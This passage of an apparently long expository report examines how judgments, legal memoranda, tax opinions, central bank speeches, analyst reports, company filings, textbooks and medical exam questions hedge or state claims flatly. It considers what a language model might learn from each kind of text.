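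Many of these hedges express little doubt, however. More than half of the middle group consists of phrases such as "in my view" and "in my judgment". A judge who writes "in my judgment, the appeal fails" is announcing a result, and the phrase only shows whose opinion it is. *Continuum of stance in law* (2026), a study of legislation, judgments and academic articles, likewise classifies expressions as subjective or objective and, separately, as certain or uncertain. Without the first-person phrases in the middle group, the Hong Kong hedge rate falls to about 2.5.

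Su and colleagues suggest that judges favour the middle group because the standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities. If a judge finds it more probable than not that a driver ran a red light, the court treats this as having happened. The judge can then write "the defendant ran the light" without a hedge for the rest of the judgment. In a model's training data, the plain statement would appear many times and the doubt perhaps once.

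The Hong Kong figures also show how much a word list can overcount hedges in legal text. In the Hong Kong judgments, "may" expressed possibility 0.57 times per 1,000 words. In the Supreme Court decisions it appears 1.97 times per 1,000 words, but Vass's totals seem to include every match, whatever its meaning. If American justices use "may" for possibility about as often as Hong Kong judges do, around 70% of those matches express permission or something else. "Would" and "should" account for 30% of the Supreme Court total but are not among the Hong Kong markers.

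Scottish and Hong Kong judges seem to hedge in much the same way. Cheng and Cheng's *Epistemic modality in court judgments* compared civil judgments from the two places, and Su and colleagues report that the judges applied similar criteria. Markers of middle certainty were again the most common.

The best figures for the European Court of Human Rights come from a master's thesis, *Hedging in the Majority and Dissenting Opinions* (Mikutavičius, 2021). It covers ten majority opinions and ten dissents from that court, and the same number from the US Supreme Court, all from 2019 and 2020. The thesis counts only verbs, and not "may", so its rates leave out "probably" and most other hedges. It also counts verbs that report what someone else said. When one American dissent reports what the Court "suggests" about Congress and soon adds, "This is fantasy," the thesis counts "suggests" as a hedge even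 though the justice was in no doubt.

The last column below leaves out these reporting verbs, along with "conclude", which often introduces a decision, and "observe", which often introduces a plain fact.

| Opinions | Words | All verb hedges, per 1,000 words | Narrower count, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, majority | 58,717 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| US Supreme Court, dissent | 55,658 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
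| European Court, majority | 158,165 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| European Court, dissent | 37,291 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

American dissenters hedged less than the majority on the full count, whereas Vass found the opposite, according to the thesis. The gap disappears on the narrower count, so it probably reflects how often each side reported arguments and announced conclusions.

The gap in hedging between Strasbourg dissents and majority opinions remains and even grows. The majority writes as "the Court" and repeats many set phrases, while dissenters write as "I" or "we". Individual judges may hedge more when they write in their own names. But the sample has only ten dissents, so a few cautious judges could also have produced the difference.

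Dissenting American justices used speculative verbs such as "consider" and "think" about half as often as dissenting judges in Strasbourg. Mikutavičius suggests that politics could explain this, since American justices usually have clear political beliefs and may hedge less in order to show where they differ.

### "Clearly" in judgments and briefs

*It must be obvious that this line of argument is utterly inconsistent…* (Mazzi, 2015) counts hedges and boosters in 46 judgments of the Irish Supreme Court and 50 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, all connected with agriculture. The Irish judges wrote "clearly" 129 times, about once every 2,700 words, often to stress the reading of the law they preferred. They also wrote "no doubt" 45 times and "undoubtedly" 28 times. The hedge "might" alone appears 203 times, about as often as those three boosters together.

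The EU judges preferred "must", which they used 3.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.19 in Ireland. Much of this comes from set phrases. "Must be interpreted as meaning that" occurs 90 times in the 50 EU judgments, typically where the court tells a national court how to read an EU law. Mazzi treats the phrase as a booster, but it is also the standard way to give the ruling, and the judges would presumably use it in both easy and hard cases.

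Boosters can be a sign that someone disagrees. The linguist Szcyrbak notes that some modal adverbs are associated with alternative viewpoints and doubt. A writer doesn't need "clearly" to state an undisputed fact, but a lawyer may well write that a contract is clearly void when the other side says it is valid.

Lawyers who often use intensifiers such as "clearly", "obviously" and "very" in appeal briefs tend to get worse results, particularly if their side brought the appeal. This finding comes from a 2008 study by Lance Long and William Christensen, described in *Does the quality of writing matter?*, a summary of research on legal briefs. Long and Christensen did not claim that the words caused the losses. Lawyers with weak cases may rely more on emphasis, or judges may distrust it.

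The pattern has an exception, which the study's abstract, quoted in *How “Intense” is Your Appellate Panel?*, calls "an unexpected result". When the court's own opinion was full of intensifiers, appellants who also used many tended to do better. Judges who write emphatically may prefer emphatic briefs, or a judge who agrees with a brief may pick up its wording.

### Do opinions make close cases look easy?

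The legal scholar Dan Simon has argued that judicial opinions present close cases as one-sided. A case may reach a high court because good lawyers and lower courts disagreed about it, yet the judges who decide it often write as if nearly every argument favored the winner.

Simon's explanation is psychological. In his experiments with the psychologist Keith Holyoak, people rated a set of arguments and then decided an invented libel case involving the same arguments. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted towards the side they chose, and the case looked easier to them than it had at the start. If judges think the same way, the certainty in their opinions is sincere but comes partly from having decided.

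Hong Kong judges hedged almost four times as often as they boosted, and more than twice as often even without phrases like "in my view". At first sight, this goes against Simon, because an opinion that makes a case look easy should have fewer hedges.

But a hedge rate doesn't show which claims the judge hedged. Simon's argument is about the balance between the two sides. A judge can hedge the facts, the scope of the ruling and the loser's best point while leaving no doubt about the outcome, which is roughly what Vass found in the five Supreme Court opinions. Concessions to the losing side are especially misleading in a count, because they raise the hedge rate while making the result look more secure.

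Evidence on boosters gives Simon some support. Long and Christensen found that when a judge dissented, both the majority and the dissent used more intensifiers. A dissent is a fair sign that a case was close, so the language in these opinions was more emphatic when the answer was less obvious. But people also naturally become more emphatic when a colleague contradicts them, and judges would do so even if Simon's psychological account were wrong.

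Some judicial hedging depends on who will read the opinion. Hinkle and colleagues studied opinions from 1998 to 2001 on criminal procedure, discrimination and the environment, written by US district judges, whose decisions go to a circuit court on appeal. They expected judges to hedge more when their politics differed from those of the circuit judges, because a hedged statement is harder to prove wrong and gives a reviewing court less to attack. Certain types of hedging did increase with ideological distance. Two judges equally sure of a ruling could therefore hedge it differently because they sat under different circuit courts.

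A better test of Simon's argument would compare unanimous decisions with five-to-four decisions from the same court, counting only the hedges attached to the main legal conclusion. The thesis on the two courts can't provide this comparison because every case in it had a dissent, but it does show that the courts treat disagreement differently. The American majority opinions often answer the dissent directly. The Strasbourg majorities do not respond to the dissent's arguments, so someone who read only their reasoning would not learn why other judges had disagreed.

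So the evidence supports Simon better on outcomes than on opinions as a whole. The outcome matters more for the imitation hypothesis. Judgments contain a moderate number of hedges, but each judgment ends with a single answer to the dispute, however close the case was. A model could learn from judgments to give a single answer without learning to drop hedges.

### How advisers express likelihood

Clients pay legal advisers to tell them how likely an outcome is. In American law firms, this assessment usually appears in a legal memorandum, which a junior lawyer writes for a senior one. Takahashi, in *Modality in L2 Legal Writing*, a close reading of memoranda by six foreign students at a US law school, describes the memorandum's main function as predicting the "probable" outcome of a case. The junior lawyer compares the client's facts with those of earlier cases and judges whether they are similar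 enough for the same rule to apply.

A legal memorandum sets out the facts, the questions, brief answers, a discussion and a conclusion. The brief answer is often "probably yes" or "probably not", followed by the main reason. Unlike an advocate's brief, the memorandum has to cover the weaknesses of the client's case as well as its strengths, because the firm will use it to decide whether to sue or settle. Too much hedging would make it less useful, because a senior lawyer learns very little from reading that the client "might possibly have some prospect of success".

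American tax lawyers have gone further and given particular words a fixed order of strength. A tax opinion tells a client how likely a court would be to uphold a position, such as a deduction, if the tax authority challenged it. The main levels, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Wording | Chance of success | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20–25% | Lawyers' rule of thumb |
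| Substantial authority | About 40% | Lawyers' rule of thumb |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | US Treasury regulations |
| Should | About 70–75% | Lawyers' rule of thumb |
| Will | At least 90–95% | Lawyers' rule of thumb |

Only the figure for "more likely than not" is official. The regulations place "substantial authority" between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not" but give no percentage for either of the lower levels, and lawyers differ on the exact numbers for all the other levels. A taxpayer who loses in court can often avoid a penalty if the position had substantial authority, so a client may have good reason to pay for an opinion that gives a position less than an even chance.

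These hedges follow set rules, like "probably" and "may" in systematic reviews that use GRADE, and outsiders can easily misread them. In everyday English, "the court should allow the deduction" could be a recommendation or a mild hope, but in a tax opinion it expresses more confidence than "more likely than not". A model that had seen few tax opinions would probably give "should" its everyday meaning.

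### One question in three styles

Suppose a city bans "vehicles" from its parks, and the police fine someone for riding an electric scooter there. Does the ban cover scooters? Here are invented answers in the styles of a judgment, a memorandum and a law review article.

A judgment:

> The ordinance prohibits vehicles in the park. An electric scooter carries a rider under its own power and is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word. Although the defendant rode slowly, the ordinance makes no exception for slow riders. We uphold the fine.

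A memorandum:

> A scooter is probably a "vehicle" under the ordinance. The ordinance does not define "vehicle", and no appeal court has applied it to a scooter. A court would probably follow the decision that treated a moped as a vehicle, since scooters and mopeds both have motors. Our client can argue that a scooter is closer to a bicycle, which the city allows, but that argument is unlikely to succeed.

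A law review article:

> What the city wanted to prevent seems to matter more than whether a scooter is more like a moped or a bicycle, so courts may be asking the wrong question. The ban arguably does not cover a silent motor if the city wanted quiet, but perhaps it does if the city wanted safety. The council's records suggest that it wanted both.

On a strict reading, the judgment has no hedges, the memorandum has three ("probably" twice and "unlikely") and the article has five ("may", "seems", "arguably", "perhaps" and "suggest"). The judgment and the memorandum reach the same answer, but only the memorandum includes a warning that no appeal court has decided the point. The article gives no answer.

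Someone who asks a model about a scooter fine needs an answer much like a legal memorandum. But law firms usually keep their memoranda private, while courts publish many of their judgments.

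## How much do economics and finance texts hedge?

Companies hedge little when they report past results and more when they predict future ones. Professional forecasters hedge a good deal, but an analyst's recommendation is often a single word, such as "buy". Varttala found about 31 hedges per 1,000 words in economics research articles, well above the rate for medicine, but investors mostly read accounts, forecasts and advice rather than research articles.

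The people who write these texts have different duties. Accountants must report figures for the past year, and a company that publishes false ones can end up in court. Nobody can know next year's figures, so a careful forecaster explains what could go wrong, and US law gives companies a reason to do so at length. An adviser has to choose even when the forecast is uncertain, because a client with money to invest either buys a share or doesn't.

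### Reporting the past year

Kranich and Bicsár found 105 hedges in 38,325 words of letters to shareholders from large American companies, or 2.7 per 1,000 words. Of these, 71 concerned the future, 29 the present and only five the past. Kranich and Bicsár did not count the sentences about each period, so their counts don't show how the rates of hedging compare. But five is very few, because two of the three standard parts of a letter deal with the year just ended.

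German companies used 60 such expressions in 41,729 words, about half the American rate. They presumably faced similar uncertainty, so the gap looks like a difference in convention. Kranich and Bicsár expected Americans to hedge out of politeness, for example by writing "Perhaps that's why" before boasting of low staff turnover. If so, a larger share of hedges in the American letters than in the German ones should have concerned the present and past, where the writer already knows the facts. The American share was slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

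A plain figure in a company's accounts can still be an estimate. Cassidy (2015), in *Between the Hedges*, studied the language of 106 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In one of them, General Electric explains that when a cost could fall anywhere in a range and every amount is equally likely, it records the low end. If cleaning up a polluted site could cost between $10 million and $50 million, for example, the balance sheet would show $10 million. A note elsewhere might give the range, but the figure on the balance sheet would have no hedge.

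### Forecasters and central banks

Linguists have studied hedging in economic forecasts since the 1980s. In *Schematic structure and the modulation of propositions in economics forecasting text* (1988), Pindi examined reports and surveys that major corporate bodies had published for expert readers, and concluded that hedging was a key feature of the genre. In an earlier paper, Pindi and the linguist Thomas Bloor had grouped hedging with two other ways of playing safe: attributing a forecast to someone else and making it conditional. Searching for a list of hedge words misses many conditions. "Growth will reach 2% if oil prices stay low" contains no obvious hedge, but it doesn't commit the forecaster to any figure if oil prices rise.

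Editors add some of the hedges in forecasts. A financial specialist told Pindi and Bloor that German reports "say they will do this they will do that" and added, "we soften all that." The editors presumably softened the wording without new evidence about the German economy.

Central bankers have more to lose from a careless forecast, because markets react to their words. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, joked that anyone who found him unduly clear must have misunderstood. Central banks have since become more open, but they still hedge. Resche (2015), in *Hedging in the discourse of central banks*, studied 103 speeches and testimonies given between 2008 and 2013 by the heads of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England. Hedging devices made up 4.8% to 5.8% of the words, depending on the bank.

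That is far above Varttala's rate for economists, but the two counts can't be compared because Resche's includes passive constructions, "we", "therefore", "currently" and boosters such as "clearly" and "sharply". Resche reasoned that a central banker runs many risks, including causing a panic, and that a confident phrase can protect against some of them. This may be a good account of what the speeches are for, but a total that includes confident phrases is useless as a measure of doubt.

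Resche expected hedging to peak in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis was at its worst, but it did so only at the European Central Bank. The hedging rate barely changed at the Federal Reserve, and at the Bank of England it rose from 4.8% to 5.8% after 2009. Resche suggests that the weak recovery was harder to predict than expected, though a change of topic could also have raised such a broad count.

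The examples are more informative than the totals. Central bankers called the recovery "fragile", "gentle", "gradual", "modest" and "sluggish". Few lists of hedging words would include any of these, but "a gentle recovery" is hard to prove wrong because it fits many growth rates.

A central bank's forecast can also change what people do. In 2009, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, said its interest rate "should remain" at 0.25% until at least the middle of 2010 if the bank was to meet its inflation target. Carney called this "an expectation, not a promise". People who took it as a promise might have borrowed more, and the bank would have hurt them by raising rates early. The hedge left the bank free to do so, whatever Carney privately expected.

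Speakers seem to use different hedges from writers. *Features of hedging strategies performed by the Federal Reserve Chair*, a study of press conferences, found that the most common types were what Prince and colleagues call adaptors, such as "somewhat", and plausibility shields, such as "I think". The doctors in Cosman's Covid-19 articles avoided such expressions.

### What analysts put into words

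Analysts at banks and brokers forecast company profits and recommend shares. In *Argumentation in Financial Analyst Reports*, Denti examined two series that Goldman Sachs published between November 2009 and November 2011. The Weekly Kick Starts gave the bank's own views on the coming week. The Beige Books were longer quarterly reports, based largely on what company executives said when presenting their results.

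| Word | Kick Starts (98,944 words), per 1,000 | Beige Books (207,073 words), per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| will | 4.24 | 3.93 |
| may | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| could | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| should | 0.82 | 0.63 |

"Will" was the most common modal verb in both series. It is also the ordinary way to talk about the future in English, so Denti's reading of it as a sign of certainty, especially among overconfident executives, is doubtful. In one of Denti's examples, the Goldman analysts use "will" but present the claim as an opinion, writing that a result is "consistent with our view that" growth in emerging economies "will" lead to faster sales.

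The counts of "may" and "could" are better evidence. Together, the two words appear about 50% more often in the Kick Starts than in the Beige Books, so the analysts probably hedged more than the executives did. However, some of the matches may come from standard disclaimers, which would read the same however risky the forecast was. Denti's search results show several copies of a sentence that begins "As a result, investors should be", apparently the bank's usual warning about conflicts of interest.

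Analysts also combine hedges with exact numbers. In February 2011, Goldman's economists estimated that a lasting 10% rise in the oil price "could" reduce US growth by 0.2% that year and 0.4% the next. The estimate gives the size of the possible effect to a tenth of a percentage point but not how likely it is.

In *Vague Knowledge*, Xiao and Zang (2025) tested whether the hedged parts of analyst reports contain anything useful. They used 241,045 reports from 1995 to 2012 about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They argue that analysts know some things too vaguely to turn them into numbers. For example, an analyst who hears that customers "seem happier" can write that down but can't easily convert it into cents of profit per share.

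Xiao and Zang found that the tone of an analyst's report helped predict how far its profit forecast would miss, which means the forecast did not reflect everything the analyst knew. They measured vagueness by hedging words, which appeared in 38% of sentences. The link between tone and forecast errors was two to almost three times as strong in the vaguer reports, so when analysts hedged more, their tone conveyed more information that was missing from their forecasts.

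*Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2024) supports the first part of this finding. The text of more than 1.1 million reports strongly predicted both the errors in analysts' forecasts and later revisions to those forecasts.

The words and the numbers may also differ because some analysts deliberately keep their forecasts low. In April 2010, Goldman's strategists noted that company profits had beaten forecasts by 16% on average, compared with 3.3% historically, yet most analysts had not worked the strong results into their full-year forecasts. The strategists thought that the analysts might be worried about the recovery, or might be keeping forecasts low so that companies could beat them again. An analyst in the second group would know that the number was too low, and would show optimism only in the text. This could explain why tone predicts errors, but it less clearly explains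 why the effect is so much stronger in vague reports. Xiao and Zang's account fits that pattern better.

The 38% figure is about twice the share of speculative sentences in BioScope's biology papers. But word searches overcount hedges, so analysts don't necessarily hedge twice as much as biologists.

### Scoring a company filing

Most research on hedging in company filings uses word lists from the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald. They published the lists in 2011 because general dictionaries misclassify financial terms such as "liability", which sounds bad in everyday English but is routine in accounting. One list covers uncertainty, with words such as "approximate", "contingent" and "indefinite". A much shorter list covers weak modal words, such as "might", "could" and "possible". Loughran and McDonald linked their lists as a group to share returns around the filing date,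 trading volume and later swings in the share price.

To score a filing, a program counts the words that appear on a list and divides by the total number of words. Here is an invented passage of 25 words:

> Our new drug may not win approval, and sales could fall. We hold approximately forty patents worldwide. Noteholders may convert their notes at any time.

The uncertainty list matches "may" twice, "could" and "approximately", for a score of 16%. The weak modal list matches the same words except "approximately", for a score of 12%. A whole filing would score far lower, because most of it is plain description. Only the first "may" and "could" express doubt about what will happen. "Approximately" rounds a number, and the second "may" gives noteholders a right.

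Cassidy used a different list and found "may" 11,503 times in the 106 filings, or about 109 times per filing. The thesis gives an average of 124, which doesn't match its total. To remove false matches such as "some portions of our contracts", Cassidy used a program to parse each sentence and kept only those in which a hedge governed other words. About 16% of the sentences containing a listed word passed (11,315 of 68,630).

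This test is too strict because grammar programs of this type usually attach "may" to the verb after it. In "Sales may fall", "may" therefore governs no other word, and the sentence fails the test. The true share of hedged sentences must lie between the two counts.

Cassidy also examined the positive and negative words that the hedges governed. For "possible" and "likely", more than 90% were negative. For "assurance", 88% were positive, typically because companies write that there can be "no assurance" of something good. In a filing, a hedged statement such as "our new drug may not win approval" is itself the warning, whereas "may" in a medical article usually weakens a finding that the author wants readers to accept. A filing full of "may" is therefore a long list of possible problems, and it can accompany very confident claims about the business.

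Kim (2018), in *The Effect of Uncertain and Weak Modal Words in 10-K Filings*, found that analysts forecast profits more accurately and disagreed less when filings used more uncertain and weak modal words, after allowing for how readable and how positive the filings were. This counts against the idea that companies use vague wording to hide bad news, which should make heavily hedged filings harder for analysts to use. Companies with more volatile businesses used more of these words and older companies used fewer, as one would expect if the words reflected real uncertainty.

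Cookson, Moon and Noh (2020), in *Imprecise and Informative*, reached a similar conclusion with another list. They collected words that were unusually common in 433 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged for weasel words, compared with nearby untagged sentences. They then calculated the percentage of these words in 10-Ks from 1997 to 2015. Companies with high percentages had unusually good stock returns over the next ten weeks, and the gains did not reverse later. Insiders at these companies also bought more shares.

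Cookson and colleagues think that vague wording often describes promising projects at an early stage. Words that appeared near the vague ones included "clinical trial" and "product candidate", and the effect was stronger for companies that wrote more about research. But the list of vague words includes "other" and "various", which are hardly hedges, and some of the score may just reflect what a company does. A drug developer, for example, has to write about trials that could fail.

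### Legal protection for forecasts

American companies also have a legal reason to hedge. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts and plans. Before the act, a company whose forecast was wrong could more easily face an expensive lawsuit from shareholders who said it had misled them.

The act can protect a company from such a lawsuit if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It can also protect the company if the shareholders fail to prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. It does not protect statements about the past or figures in the financial statements, so companies have little to gain from adding such warnings to them.

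A company can state a forecast without a hedge and put the caution elsewhere in the same filing. It might write "We will open 50 stores next year" and warn many pages later that planning delays and rising rents could prevent this. Someone who quotes only the forecast will make the company sound more certain than the full filing does.

Such warnings protect the company, but the law also requires them to contain some information, since courts have refused to accept boilerplate as meaningful caution. "These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results", the line that Kranich and Bicsár chose for their title, is true of every forecast, so it gives an investor no information about a particular one. A warning that two planning applications are behind schedule is more useful. Courts have also found it misleading for a company to warn that something "could" happen when it already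 has.

But adding a warning takes almost no effort, and leaving one out could expose the company to a lawsuit, so lawyers have good reason to include remote risks and repeat last year's list. The findings of Kim and of Cookson and colleagues do not rule this out, because both studies compare filings that use more uncertain words with filings that use fewer. If every company included the same ten pages of standard warnings, those pages would not affect either result. The differences between filings do seem to carry information, but the warnings that every company repeats may carry very little.

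### From a forecast to "buy"

Analysts hedge their forecasts, but they have to choose one rating from a short list, usually "buy", "hold" and "sell" or similar words. This invented report is typical of the form:

> Rating: Buy. Target price: $48.
>
> We expect sales to grow by about 9% next year if the new factory opens on time. Profit margins could improve, although higher wages may offset some of the gain. We believe investors underestimate demand, but two customers provide half of revenue, and either might leave.

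The second paragraph has five hedges on a strict reading ("expect", "could", "may", "believe" and "might"), as well as a condition and two vague quantities. The first has none, although the target price depends on everything in the second. The rating would be "buy" whether the analyst thought the shares had a 60% or a 90% chance of doing well.

"Buy" is an instruction, so it has no truth value to hedge, just as a judge's "We uphold the fine" has none. An analyst could write "probably buy", but clients would want to know whether that meant "buy" or "hold". Brokers define their ratings, often in small print at the end. "Buy" might mean that the analyst expects the share to beat others in the same industry over the next twelve months, which is a forecast and a much weaker statement than "buy" appears to be.

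A published rating also isn't tailored to the reader's circumstances. In the United States, a broker who recommends a share to a particular retail customer must have reasonable grounds to think the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. The analyst doesn't know whether a reader has savings, debts or a house to buy next month, so "buy" could be bad advice for that person even if it is a sound view of the share.

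Popular personal-finance books have the same difficulty, since they advise thousands of strangers at once. In 2022, the economist James Choi compared the advice in 50 of them with economic theory. Many of the books tell readers to save a steady share of their income from an early age. In standard theory, a young doctor who expects to earn far more later might sensibly save almost nothing for now. Some books also tell people to pay off their smallest debt first, while in theory they should start with the one with the highest interest rate.

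Choi saw merit in the popular advice because it is easy to follow and allows for people's limited willpower. Paying off one small debt, for example, may encourage someone to tackle the next. The comparison covered the books' recommendations but not their wording, so it gives no hedge rate. But the advice is simple because it leaves out conditions. "Save 10% of your income" doesn't account for the reader's age, job, debts and expected pay, which all change the theoretical answer.

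## Do textbooks and exam-preparation questions state answers flatly?

Textbooks and exam-preparation questions mostly do state answers flatly. Textbook authors hedge about half as often as researchers do in journal articles, and the answer to an exam question is usually a single letter with no hedge. These texts fit the imitation hypothesis better than research articles, judgments or forecasts do. But textbook authors have good reason not to hedge, since most of what they teach is no longer in dispute. Exam writers have even better reason, because they invented the case and know the answer.

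### How a claim loses its hedges

Between 1975 and 1977, Bruno Latour, later a sociologist of science, watched biologists work in a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from speculation to facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them.

Stomach ulcers are a good example, though not one of theirs. Doctors used to blame ulcers mainly on stress and acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible, and other doctors gradually accepted this.

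| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculation | Perhaps bacteria cause some stomach ulcers. |
| 2 | Claim with a comment on the evidence | There is some evidence that *H. pylori* causes stomach ulcers. |
| 3 | Claim attributed to someone | Marshall and Warren argue that *H. pylori* causes stomach ulcers. |
| 4 | Plain statement | *H. pylori* causes stomach ulcers. |
| 5 | Unstated fact | A doctor tests an ulcer patient for *H. pylori* without explaining why. |

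A claim moves down the table as other scientists accept it, and back up if they start to doubt it. Latour and Woolgar associated type 4 statements with teaching texts. On this view, a textbook leaves out the hedge because scientists have already settled the argument over the claim.

Greg Myers, who had explained the hedges in biology articles as politeness, made a similar argument about textbooks in 1992. According to Hyland's *Metadiscourse* (2005), Myers saw textbook authors as arranging accepted knowledge into a coherent whole, whereas article authors want colleagues to accept something new. An author who makes no new claim imposes on nobody and so has no need to hedge out of politeness. Varttala adds that Myers did find some hedges in textbooks but thought they expressed uncertainty rather than politeness. If so, "may" is a better sign of real doubt in a textbook than in a research article,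 and a model could learn more about doubt from each textbook hedge, though there would be fewer of them to learn from.

Hyland is less sure that politeness disappears from textbooks. Professors choose the books their students read, and a professor who thinks a claim is shaky may object to seeing it stated as fact.

### Counts from coursebooks

Hyland counted hedges in textbooks twice. *Talking to Students* (Hyland, 1999) compared extracts from 21 introductory textbooks in microbiology, marketing and applied linguistics with research articles from those fields. The later count covered chapters from 56 textbooks in eight fields, about 500,000 words. The closest match to those chapters is a set of 240 articles, also from eight fields, in Hyland's *Disciplines and Discourses*.

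| Texts | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 21 textbooks, three fields | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Articles, same three fields | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| 56 textbooks, eight fields | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 240 articles, eight fields | 14.5 | 5.8 |

Textbook authors hedged 62% less often than researchers in the first comparison and 44% less often in the second. The second comparison is less exact because its two figures come from separate studies. Even the higher textbook rate is only about one hedge every five sentences, if sentences average 25 words.

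The textbook authors also used slightly fewer boosters (words like "clearly") than the researchers. Their writing sounds more certain because it has more plain statements.

The hedges that remain tend to concern the future, the distant past, such as how the earliest cells obtained energy, and broad generalisations that a colleague could easily challenge. In science textbooks, Hyland found hedges that marked past errors. One biology author uses "could" and "would" to report what people once argued about the order in which fungi appear, then switches to "We now know that" and a series of plain statements.

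None of these counts covers medicine, law or economics. Microbiology is close to parts of medicine, and marketing is a business subject, so the general pattern probably holds in those fields too, but the rates may differ. A medical textbook covers both anatomy, where almost everything is settled, and treatment, where much less is. An economics textbook may state the effect of a price rise flatly because the author is describing a model in which it must follow, not predicting what shoppers will do.

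Textbooks also state some debatable claims plainly. Hyland quotes an applied linguistics textbook that says, without hedging, that students who discuss each other's drafts take a more active role in their own learning. Teachers could reasonably disagree. The author may have thought the question was settled or may have been following the usual textbook style, and neither a student nor a model can tell which.

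Some teachers of academic English worry that students pick up this style and use it where it doesn't belong. Morgan (2011), in *A corpus based investigation into the relationship between propositional content and metadiscourse*, argues that foreign students read mostly textbook extracts in their English classes, and then write essays that report knowledge without arguing for it. This argument is close to an imitation hypothesis for people. But the evidence is a comparison of essays by students in China with essays by native speakers. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that textbooks caused the difference in their writing.

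### Does simplifying a text remove its hedges?

Textbooks could also state things flatly because they simplify. An author explaining DNA to beginners may leave out qualifications that would only confuse them. Popular science is a good test of this idea, since its readers are not specialists either.

Varttala counted hedges in articles from the magazine *Scientific American*, using the same broad definition as for the research articles.

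| Field | Research articles, hedges per 1,000 words | *Scientific American*, hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.05 | 38.46 |
| Technology | 21.85 | 30.90 |
| Economics | 30.65 | 28.06 |

The popular articles on medicine had 74% more hedges than the research articles. Only in economics did the rate fall, and not by much.

Part of the increase has little to do with doubt. A research article might give a death rate as 19.4%, while a magazine writer rounds it to "about 20%", and Varttala counts "about" as a hedge. Words like "often" and "many" also replace exact figures that general readers don't need. Most of these expressions are either adverbs or in Varttala's "other" category. Without those two groups, the medical hedging rate is 17.9 in the magazine and 14.1 in the research articles, so the gap shrinks to 27%. Modal verbs such as "may" and "might" are nearly twice as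 frequent in the magazine, at 6.65 per 1,000 words compared with 3.42 in the research articles.

Varttala offers several reasons. Specialists can judge for themselves how firm a finding is, but general readers need the writer to tell them. An unhedged sentence about a new drug could raise false hopes. The writers also made predictions that could turn out wrong, such as that a stroke drug "may prove safe for almost anyone". Many of them were researchers, who may have hedged out of habit. However, the magazine's editors revised the articles, and one author told Varttala that some of the wording was the editors'.

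News magazines can be much less careful. Hyland retells an example from the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock about a 1980 study of mathematical ability in boys and girls. The researchers wrote that they "favour the hypothesis" of greater male ability but acknowledged that their data fitted numerous alternatives. *Newsweek* presented the hypothesis as their conclusion, and *Time* reported that males "inherently have more mathematical ability than females". Hyland observes that, for a journalist, a hedge makes a story less newsworthy.

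Simplifying a text doesn't necessarily remove its hedges. *Scientific American*'s writers hedged, but they mostly cover recent research that is still open to challenge, while textbook authors mostly cover older, better-tested claims. This difference fits Myers's explanation better than the idea that beginners can't handle hedges. The *Newsweek* case fits neither, because the claim was new and disputed, and the journalists had other reasons to make it sound certain.

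### Casebooks ask without answering

American law students learn much of the law from casebooks, which contain edited court opinions followed by notes and questions. The editors often leave the questions unanswered. After a case about an electric scooter in a park, a casebook might ask:

> Suppose the rider had been pushing the scooter. Would the ordinance apply? Would it matter if the battery was flat?

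A hedge count reveals little about a passage like this. A word list such as Vass's would match "would" twice, but the passage makes no claim for a hedge to weaken. The editors want students to argue about the answer in class, where the teacher may not provide one either. Students who want the rule stated plainly usually buy a commercial study guide.

Legal teaching texts therefore vary in how certain they sound. A casebook would expose a model to judges' flat rulings and editors' open questions, while a study guide would give it the rule and perhaps an exception or two.

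### The parts of an exam question

Exam questions have a much stricter form. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) develops questions for the US medical licensing exam, and its guide for question writers (NBME, 2021) sets out the parts of a question. One sample question describes a 32-year-old man whose arms and legs have been getting weaker for four days.

| Part | In this question |
|---|---|
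| Vignette | He had a respiratory infection ten days ago. His face and limbs are weak on both sides, his sensation is normal, and he has no tendon reflexes. |
| Lead-in | Which diagnosis is most likely? |
| Options | Five diseases, lettered A to E. Guillain-Barré syndrome is B, and the others include polio and polymyositis. |
| Key | B |

The vignette and the lead-in make up the stem. The key is the answer that earns the mark, and the wrong options are distractors. Exam-preparation books and websites usually also explain why the key is right.

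Guillain-Barré syndrome is a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, often after an infection. The other four diseases also cause weakness, and NBME does not treat them as completely wrong. Its guide places all five on a line from least to most likely, with polio the least likely and Guillain-Barré syndrome well ahead of the rest. All the uncertainty is in the stem, where the candidate has to weigh one finding against another, and the answer sheet records only "B".

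It can be certain which diagnosis is "most likely" even when it is uncertain which disease the patient has. Suppose that 60% of patients with these findings had Guillain-Barré syndrome and 10% had each of the other four diseases. Guillain-Barré syndrome would certainly be the most likely diagnosis, yet 40% of the patients would have something else. If five options cover every possibility, the most likely one could have a probability just above 20%.

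"B" is therefore a complete and correct answer to the question. It becomes overconfident when someone turns it into a statement about the patient, as explanations in study material often do. Here is an invented explanation in that style:

> The correct answer is B. This patient has Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes weakness on both sides of the body and loss of reflexes. Polymyositis develops over weeks or months and spares the reflexes.

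A hospital doctor who saw the same man might write this:

> This is probably Guillain-Barré syndrome, given the recent infection and absent reflexes. Polymyositis seems unlikely because the weakness came on so fast. Breathing is rapid and shallow, so lung capacity needs to be measured now. Nerve tests may help confirm the diagnosis.

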